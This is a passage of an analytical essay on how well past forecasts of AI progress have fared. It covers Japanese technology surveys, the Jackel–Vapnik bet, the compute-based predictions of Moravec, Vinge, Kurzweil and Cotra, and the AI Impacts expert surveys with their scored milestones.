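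Whether that weakness mattered depended on the task. Hinton says the problems statisticians usually study have fairly few variables, a lot of noise and a simple underlying pattern, and he thinks support vector machines were a sensible choice for them. Images and speech, he says, have many more variables and a very complicated structure. Backpropagation had its biggest advantage on these tasks, but only with far more computing power and data than anyone had in the 1990s.

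### The Jackel–Vapnik bet

In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, both at Bell Labs, made two bets about neural networks. Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group, and Vapnik was the leading advocate of support vector machines. According to Hinton's lecture, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with definite conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but said he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using big neural networks of that sort.

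According to Hinton, each man's own prediction was wrong. The theory did not arrive by 2000, and people were still using the networks in 2005.

Jackel and Vapnik drew opposite conclusions about the future of neural networks, even though they shared evidence and worked on the same kind of problem at the same laboratory. With nine others, they wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared ways of recognising handwritten digits. Vapnik had already applied his own theory to reading zip codes in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Given their disagreement, a government panel would have had little chance of settling the matter by asking an expert.

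Jackel, the optimist in the bet, wagered only that someone would explain why neural networks worked, which is modest by today's standards. He did not bet that they would translate languages or write software. Hinton argues that practical obstacles held neural networks back, never a lack of theory. The best-informed people of the time may therefore have been focusing on the wrong problem. The bet is weak evidence of this, though, since two colleagues may choose a question because it is fun to argue about, not because they think it is the most important one.

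Support vector machines and neural networks both learn from data, so neither man was betting on hand-written rules. Vapnik also co-wrote *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition* with LeCun, Bengio and others. This AT&T abstract puts both methods in the same family because both learn by gradually reducing a measure of error. It notes that only a few learning algorithms could cope with inputs made up of many numbers and with very large sets of examples. That ability turned out to be a good test of which methods would matter, though it would have been hard to tell from the abstract which of the two would win.

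### Why learning got so little attention

One explanation is that people remembered earlier disappointments. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on simple neural networks left researchers with the impression that such devices were nonsense, although he says the book did not claim that. According to the magazine, the field still looked unpromising when Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio entered graduate school in the 1980s. A newspaper profile of LeCun, quoted in the blog post *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, describes neural networks as a taboo and practically dead field when he began.

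Disappointment better explains the forecasts of the late 1990s than those of the early 1990s. By the early 1990s, the 1986 paper had revived interest, the Economic Planning Agency's panel and NEDO had both included neural networks in their lists, and the number of topics on intellectual functions had just doubled. Later in the decade, the market for expert systems had shrunk, Japan's Fifth Generation project had ended and most researchers had turned away from backpropagation. Disappointment may also have affected the vocabulary, so the drop from 14 topics that used the term AI to ten may partly reflect a change of label.

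The shortage of data and computing power better explains why neural networks looked so limited. Hinton estimates that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. He also mentions a technical mistake unrelated to money. Researchers usually started their networks with connections that were too weak, so the error signal faded before it reached the early layers.

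Hinton spent his career on neural networks, so it suits him to say that they were right all along and only lacked computing power. But others agree that computing power mattered. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Liu quotes a researcher who was a graduate student at Berkeley in 1981 and who thinks that better algorithms and large collections of images both helped, but that computing power was probably the biggest change.

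Slow computers don't fully excuse a forecaster with a 30-year horizon, because people expected computers to get faster. The same 1992 survey forecast memory chips holding a billion bits by 2002 and systems that could find anything in a one-terabyte database within ten seconds by 2003. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. Someone in 1992 who knew that neural networks needed computers a thousand times faster could have predicted the 2012 breakthrough to the year. If neural networks had needed computers ten thousand times faster, the same calculation would have given about 2019.

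Nobody knew the size of the shortfall, and Hinton could estimate it only after the networks had started to work. In 1992 it was quite possible that they would need a million times more computing power, or that no amount would be enough. Forecasters also had no comparable trend to extrapolate for labelled data, because someone had to collect the examples and mark the right answers.

A third possibility is that the internet distracted forecasters. This is more plausible for the late 1990s, when Japan's survey gave networks their own heading and books and magazines covered the web heavily. It can't explain the early lists, because the 1992 survey did not mention the internet and the Economic Planning Agency's panel was more excited about high-definition television. The web later supplied much of the text and many of the pictures that researchers used to train neural networks, so people who correctly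 predicted its growth were, without realizing it, predicting one of the things machine learning lacked.

The design of the surveys probably played a part as well, though Japan's categories were not fixed. The number of fields fell from 16 to 14 between the fifth and sixth surveys, and NISTEP reports that of the 1,072 topics in the sixth, 459 (43%) were new, 233 were modified and 380 were unchanged. The working groups therefore had plenty of room to add machine learning if they had wanted to.

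Dividing the work by field may have been more of a problem than keeping the same fields. The construction group considered construction robots, the life science group considered proteins, and no group was specifically responsible for a method that would be useful to all of them. The rules also favoured developments that researchers in Japan were likely to lead. Kuwahara and colleagues found that Japanese experts rated other countries ahead in software, so a software method from abroad was less likely to get its own topic. The rules still allowed technologies that Japan would import.

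Another problem is that the Delphi method, according to Kuwahara and colleagues, favours majority opinions and draws dissenters towards them. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had dismissed backpropagation. If a survey had asked about it, a few people like Hinton or Jackel might have given early dates, but the median would have hidden them, as Yokoo believed happened with cloning.

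### Whether the omission was reasonable

Defenders of the forecasters can argue that the forecasts fit the evidence available at the time. In 1998, leading machine-learning researchers would probably have said that support vector machines had replaced neural networks. Networks with many layers did not work well outside a few special cases, and their supporters could not say how much more data or computing power they would need. It would be unfair to fault a government panel for not predicting the success of an approach that most specialists had rejected.

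This is a good defence of forecasts that missed neural networks, but a much weaker one of forecasts that missed machine learning, because the specialists who rejected neural networks had moved to a different way of learning from data. By then speech recognition had already shifted away from hand-written rules, and banks were relying on learned programs to read cheques. A forecaster could have expected machine learning to keep spreading without taking sides between Jackel and Vapnik.

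Caution doesn't explain the gap in Japan's surveys either. The 1992 topics include a permanent base on the Moon by 2015, a crewed landing on Mars by 2018 and aircraft carrying particle accelerators to repair the ozone hole by 2008. A topic about programs learning from examples to recognise objects or translate text would have been modest by comparison. Adding one would also have taken little effort, since the working groups only had to ask the question and respondents could have said that it would not happen before 2020.

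The importance of neural networks is, however, easier to see in hindsight. In 1993 NEDO listed them alongside artificial life and genetic algorithms, which had their own enthusiasts but have mattered much less since. NISTEP singled out genetic algorithms as an area of AI that was attracting attention. Picking the right approach would have taken luck as well as judgement. This uncertainty was a reason to list several approaches, as NEDO did, rather than leave them all out.

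A probability would have suited the evidence better than a date. In 1995, a forecaster could sensibly have given neural networks a one-in-five chance of becoming the leading approach to AI by 2020. That forecast would have scored a poor 0.64 on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, but it would still have been more useful to a planner than a list that omitted neural networks.

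## Forecasts from computing power: Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and biological anchors

While the Delphi surveys collected experts' judgements, a few forecasters relied on a calculation. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out how fast computing was getting cheaper, and read off the year when a machine as powerful as a brain would become affordable. With *A* for the computing that a fixed sum buys in year *Y*, *N* for the amount the brain does, and *D* for the number of years in which computing per dollar doubles:

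date = Y + D × log₂(N / A)

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so even large errors in that estimate move the date relatively little. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves it by only five years, and a thousandfold error by 15. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it multiplies the whole wait. The formula gives a date only for the hardware, and human-level AI could come before then or long after.

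### From the retina to the 2020s

The best-known forecast of this kind, in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), scales up from the retina. Moravec chose the retina because biologists understood it well and he had spent years writing robot vision programs that did a similar job. The human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

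Moravec set the price at $1,000 because he reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. In 1990, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS at that price would take 26.6 doublings. He reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1990, those rates give 2043, 2030 and 2017. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s and said it would reach home computers before 2030.

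The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the one from the retina to the whole brain, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as efficiently as a layer of the retina that detects edges. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so if his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have called one three-hundredth plausible instead.

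His estimates had already changed several times, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts:

| When he made the estimate | Brain's computing, in operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories received | In about 20 years |
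| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | 2020s, or "about 2030" as he put it in 2004 |

Moravec's first two dates depended on projects that nobody funded. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised the computing target tenfold and cut the budget to a tenth, but the date hardly moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. In the 1970s, colleagues had considered his estimate of a trillion operations horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

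Moravec attributed AI's long run of disappointing results to weak hardware. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept working with about 1 MIPS, which he considered barely enough to match an insect, because their budgets had shrunk and more groups were sharing the money. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print and take dictation. If he was right, AI's earlier failures were a poor guide to its future progress.

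### The hardware people bought

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast held up well, though progress did not follow the path he described. He expected chips with more than 100,000 MIPS by about 2008. A later version of his argument, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, equates the personal computers of 2008 with a brain weighing a tenth of a gram, or about 7,000 MIPS on his scale. That is about one-fifteenth of what he had expected, but still enough to keep a $1,000 machine roughly on course to match the human brain's computing power in the late 2020s.

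Ordinary processors then improved more slowly, and graphics cards, originally designed for video games, made up the difference. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at about $2,000 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money), has a peak speed of about 105 trillion calculations per second, almost exactly Moravec's figure for the brain. But the price does not include the rest of the computer, and Moravec was counting instructions on a general-purpose machine, while a graphics card reaches its peak only on work that it can split into thousands of identical steps. Neural networks use the kind of arithmetic that graphics cards do well, so this difference matters less for AI than for most software.

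Moravec expected supercomputers to exceed the brain's power by about 2008, and they did. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Their failure to produce human-level AI therefore doesn't contradict his forecast, but it does show that the existence of sufficiently powerful computers wasn't enough.

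Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2048, though people sometimes give his date as the 2020s. He compared human skills to a landscape that computing was slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess was in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century". The order already looks partly wrong. Jones and Bergen found that language models can pass for people in short typed conversations, while robots are still much clumsier than people at housework.

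### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the same trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to argue that technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than any human. Progress would then become so fast that nobody could foresee what followed, an event he called the Singularity. His abstract said the means to create such minds would exist "within thirty years", but he knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying that for thirty years, so he also gave dates. He would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

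He said he based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's power. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion, or another 50 years at one doubling every 18 months. Vinge thought that if this second group was right, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to manage the complexity of designing better chips, and the Singularity might never come.

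The window is still open, with just over four years left. Vinge was right that it would not happen before 2005, although few people would have expected otherwise. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates and said hardware still seemed to be on the path Moravec had forecast.

Even in 2031, it may be hard to judge whether Vinge's prediction came true. He counted four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. If a person helped by a computer counts as superhuman, someone could claim that the prediction was already true that year. But he mainly described a runaway process in which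 superhuman minds build better ones. That standard is much more demanding, and nothing has clearly met it yet.

### Grading Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil made far more checkable predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technology's performance per dollar grows exponentially and that the growth rate itself increases. Several people have graded his predictions for 2009 and 2019, with very different results.

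| Graders | List | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 (147 predictions) | 86%, including 8% "essentially correct" | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 (172 statements) | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 (171 statements) | 30% | 57% |
| 34 later volunteers | 2019 (105 statements) | 24% | 67% |

The first row comes from Kurzweil's long defence of his predictions, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). The next two come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Armstrong recruited one set of graders himself, and a colleague recruited the other through Youtopia, a volunteering website. The figures for 2019 were reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. In the volunteers' rows, "right" includes "weakly true" and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The remaining verdicts were "cannot decide".

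Lateness explains little of the gap between 86% and 42%. Kurzweil called predictions "essentially correct" when he expected them to come true within a year or two, and counting them all as wrong would lower his score only to 78%. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* (2013) also reports that the volunteers were told to allow him until 2011.

The wording of the predictions explains much more of the disagreement. Kurzweil marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by including music players and cameras among portable computers. He called it essentially correct that people typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, partly by counting the several processors inside one device separately. Armstrong's volunteers had instructions to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood. Kurzweil would have a fair complaint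 if some of them didn't know what was on the market. He said a critic had wrongly marked as false his prediction of displays that project images onto the retina, which the US Army had used for years.

The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. In one passage Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer reported marking the first statement false and the second true, which gives the passage a score of 50% even though its only ambitious claim was wrong. A software engineer later checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found that only 7% were accurate. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 86%, because the list isn't the same as the 147 predictions.

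The engineer also graded other well-known futurists, and the highest score among those he could grade was 10%. He found that they tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject, and seldom studied their own mistakes. People with deep knowledge of the field they were predicting did much better, but he picked them from memory, knowing that they had been right, so the comparison is biased in their favor.

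Kurzweil says he began forecasting to time his own inventions well, so timing is arguably the fairest standard for judging his predictions. Yet he has written that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he would lose his bet with Kapor but his vision would still be "essentially correct". That four-year delay would probably matter to an investor who needed the product in 2029.

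### Kurzweil's hardware and its uses

Kurzweil's method is about hardware, so his hardware predictions are worth grading separately. He predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. He marked this correct because a graphics card with a peak of 0.9 trillion cost about $500 and the rest of the computer cost about the same. He also predicted that by 2009 a leading supercomputer would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. The fastest machine he could name from that time had passed 1 million billion, and IBM planned to have a 20-million-billion machine running in 2012. That would be three years late, which just counts as on time for a ten-year forecast under Mullins's 30% rule.

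The same method failed badly for 2019. Kurzweil expected that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost about $6,000 that year, in 2019 dollars. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 with its best processor and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, nearly 2,000 times fewer than Kurzweil expected. Spending the $6,000 on graphics cards would have bought more computing power, but still about 300 times too little.

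For both of Kurzweil's price predictions to hold, computing per dollar had to rise more than 3,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every ten months. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's, and he allowed until the 2020s for computers to reach it, so he could be nearly right about hardware while Kurzweil was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

Predictions about what people would do with computers had a mixed record. The New Atlantis singled out a failed prediction from the 2009 list, that advances in computing would bring continued expansion and falling prices throughout the economy. The volunteers who graded the 2019 list were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Each was about virtual reality or remote presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller seems to be in the room.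 The statement they rated most accurate, that the human underclass would still be an issue, did not depend on a forecast about computing.

Kurzweil's predictions about software held up better than those about hardware, which one might not expect from a forecaster whose theory is about hardware. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that he had predicted widespread neural networks, live captions and everyday machine translation by 2019, and that several of these had become real only in the last few years. The same reader judged his prediction of carbon nanotube computer chips completely wrong.

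### Biological anchors

The most elaborate extension of Moravec's calculation is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which isn't quite the same as human-level AI. The bigger change from Moravec's method was that she estimated the computing needed to train a system comparable to a brain, rather than to run one. That amount is far larger and much more relevant to machine learning.

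Cotra took about 10¹⁵ calculations per second as her central estimate for the brain, ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. She then used biology to suggest how much training might take, in six ways:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. A billion seconds (about 32 years) at 10¹⁵ calculations per second comes to 10²⁴.
- The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, about 10⁴¹ calculations.
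- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing as a brain, and estimate its training from how existing networks scale. They differ in how long the model must act before it finds out whether it did well, from seconds to years.

She gave the neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that none of them was right. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and keep growing. The result was a probability for each year, with a median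 of about 2050.

Two years later Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, unlike I. J. Good, who had moved his date later as the years passed. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that models might not need the longer and more expensive kinds of training. Progress had also continued, with no major sign that making networks larger had stopped improving them. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of about 2036 for a different milestone, AI able to do nearly all remote jobs.

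Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay that biology is a poor guide to how much computing AI needs. Brains and trained networks work differently, he wrote, and a new algorithm can change the requirement by an enormous factor, so he saw Cotra's method as a more elaborate version of Moravec's mistake. Cotra's defenders reply that rough limits are better than none, and that her model allows for better algorithms. But her lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and at the rate she assumes computing prices will fall, closing that gap would take about 140 years. Most of the precision in her median forecast comes from the weights she gave the anchors, which are a matter of judgement.

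Later evidence also suggests that Cotra assumed too slow a rate of progress in algorithms. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. Epoch also estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is about twenty times the computing in a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 did not transform the world. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight, so this counts mainly against simpler versions of the argument.

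### Machine learning, or only its fuel

Forecasters could predict the hardware without knowing what software would run on it. Kurzweil did expect neural networks to spread, but alongside genetic algorithms, and he expected engineers to copy the networks' designs from brain scans. The Japanese experts of 1992 had made a similar assumption about neuroscience. Vinge predicted that developing the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", and would probably require hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. This was sensible, but it left open where the software would come from.

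Moravec observed in 1998 that programmers could write the best programs for 1-MIPS machines by hand, but that programs for 100-MIPS machines had so many settings that learning adjusted them better. Software for reading print had already moved from hand-made rules to learning from examples, and he expected learning "of all sorts" to become increasingly important. He also suggested that factory supercomputers would process large training sets and distil the results into programs, which manufacturers would copy into many cheaper robots. Companies now train language models once on huge clusters of chips and run many copies, which is fairly close to what he described.

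That is an exception to the claim that forecasters of the 1990s overlooked machine learning. But Moravec didn't predict that one trained program would handle many unrelated tasks. His calculations extrapolated processing power and left out both learning and the supply of training data, though he knew the data took effort to collect. For the speech program Sphinx II, researchers at Carnegie Mellon had recorded hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers, whom they rewarded with pizza and ice cream.

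Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on AI. His date depended on a brain's worth of computing costing $1,000, because he thought nobody would spend millions of dollars on a machine to do what people could do. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A company can justify that expense because it can sell the use of one trained model to millions of customers, which follows from Moravec's own point about copying. If he had applied that point to the price, he might have dropped the $1,000 condition and given an earlier date.

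Moravec's idea that AI advances when researchers get faster machines has held up better. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest trained on two video-game graphics cards, which a university group could afford. Their combined peak speed was about 3 trillion calculations per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The method was decades old, which fits his view that researchers had been waiting for hardware, although they had also needed a large collection of labelled pictures.

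If human-level AI arrives around 2030, all three men will look prescient, but this would be weaker evidence for their method than it seems. Vinge relied partly on Moravec's estimate, so their dates are not independent. Vinge's window was also 25 years wide, so it would have had a one-in-four chance of containing the event even if the event were equally likely to happen at any time in the century after 1993. A date can also be right because errors cancel. Moravec expected ordinary processors to keep improving faster than they did, but he didn't foresee that graphics cards would replace them for AI work, or that companies would pay for machines thousands of times more expensive than the one he had in mind.

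## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys also include researchers who, unlike Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, have not published their own predictions. The earliest known survey on human-level AI is from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said how soon they expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later (the total is 101% because of rounding).

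The first answer had turned out wrong by 1992. The deadline for the second passed in 2022, when language models could write fluent prose but could do few jobs on their own, so on any ordinary reading it was wrong too. The people who said more than 50 years were right to expect a long wait, but their answer covered every date after 2022 and presumably also never.

Going further is hard because the survey apparently didn't ask respondents how confident they were. Someone who was 90% sure of the 20-to-50-year answer would have ticked the same box as someone who gave it a 40% chance, but their Brier penalties should be 0.81 and 0.16 respectively. The 27% also can't be used as the group's probability of human-level AI by 1992. If all 67 respondents had thought there was a 27% chance of it by then, they might all have ticked a later box, and the share would have been zero.

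### Four surveys since 2016

The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005. AI Impacts began the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

In each round, the survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. They are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This standard is stricter than the 1972 survey's, since a machine as intelligent as an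 adult might still do a task worse than a specialist, or cost more.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after collecting the answers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

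The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, eight because time passed and 19 because the expected date moved earlier.

Some of that change could come from asking different people. In the discussion under *2022 AI expert survey results*, a survey team member said that the 2022 round had asked mostly new respondents the old questions. AI Impacts also went from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023. The change of venues can't explain the last five years of the shift, though, because the 2024 round used the same six. Researchers' expectations probably did change, so the 2016 forecast, the 2024 forecast or both will turn out to be far from correct.

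### A year or a probability

The dates in the table were calculated, because few people answered in a form that gives a date directly. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the participants for the years in which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, so each person supplied three points. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve through each of the 1,714 sets of answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

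*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040, even though two of the three think human-level AI will more likely come later. The choice of method probably also explains why some accounts of the 2016 survey give 2056 instead of 2061. The median answer among people who named a year was 40 years, while the averaged curve reached 50% after 45 years.

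The form of the question matters more. In 2016, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. If the chance were the same every year, a 30% chance in 40 years would reach 50% after about 78 years. Similarly, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to write a top-forty song within 10 years, but put the chance at 27.5% when the question specified 10 years.

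AI Impacts said that people consistently gave later forecasts when asked for a probability. Patrick Levermore, who later scored the survey, checked ten of its narrower questions and disagreed. Asking for a probability produced later forecasts on five questions, the same forecast on three, and earlier forecasts on two. So the wording affects the answers, but moving every date by a fixed amount would not correct for it.

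### Every task and every occupation

There is a larger discrepancy between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the latest survey it is 2098, 56 years later.

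The gap has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 for the full automation of labour was a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years. The 2022 survey gave 2164 and the 2023 survey 2116. The gap has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 and then 56, but the two dates still contradict each other.

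The survey paper does not establish why the gap is so large, but suggests that the definitions and wording account for part of it. One possible reason is that the occupations question follows questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may bring difficult cases to mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and people may answer it by thinking of what AI is already good at. Writers can accurately quote either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, depending on whether they want an early or a late date.

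A looser definition gives much earlier answers. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. But 52.4% of the researchers thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Those figures imply that at least 18% thought both that it needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years, so some must expect the breakthrough very soon or have read the questions loosely. The sample is small, but it shows that forecasts of human-level AI will be hard to score if researchers can't agree on whether it has arrived.

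### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and some of the predicted dates have passed. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, if it chose to. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the answers six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year a laboratory might need, he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

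He counted 10 of the 32 milestones as having happened, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, also made it worse.

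Another edition of the same post gives 0.19 instead of 0.21. Levermore used only the 10%, 50% and 90% points and rounded down between them, so a task with a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten counted as 10% between those dates. Applying that rule to his published table gives 0.21. Levermore points out that the rounding makes the experts look a little worse than they were.

But someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen could have said 31% every time and scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts. Nobody knew that number in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right, though they were not much good at predicting which ten would happen.

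Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts at random among the milestones, which gave a score of 0.31. He took it as slight evidence that experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled them only once. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage is roughly half what his test suggests.

The experts had given eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of happening by then. Four of those eight happened, compared with six of the other 24. Eight milestones picked at random would include at least four that happened about 19% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

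Of the four expected milestones that did not happen, three involved video games and one was folding laundry. The six surprises were writing good Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining the program's own moves in a game, and making a video from a photograph. These six account for about 70% of the experts' total penalty. All but the video involve language or code. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

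The result for games needs some caution because the question was about what a laboratory could do if it chose to, while Levermore could only count what laboratories had shown in public. Some of the missing games may have been feasible but no longer interesting enough to attempt. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, but the milestone required beating the very best, and DeepMind then moved on to other problems.

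### Milestones since 2023

By the summer of 2026, the experts' even-chance dates had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones. If their forecasts were well calibrated, about 18 of the 32 should be feasible by now. Several can still only be graded with a good deal of argument, but these are among the clearer or more important cases:

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
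| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | About 2022 | Robots folded laundry in demonstrations from 2024, but slowly |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | GPT-4 earned the top grade on a US high-school history exam that includes essays, in March 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Levermore judged this feasible by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90 |
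| Find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2066 | In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts with its account of AI progress in mathematics |

AI managed the essay almost exactly when forecast, two weeks after Levermore had marked it as not yet done. His verdicts on answering questions were open to dispute in early 2023 but now look right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the leading models score higher than experts with PhDs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

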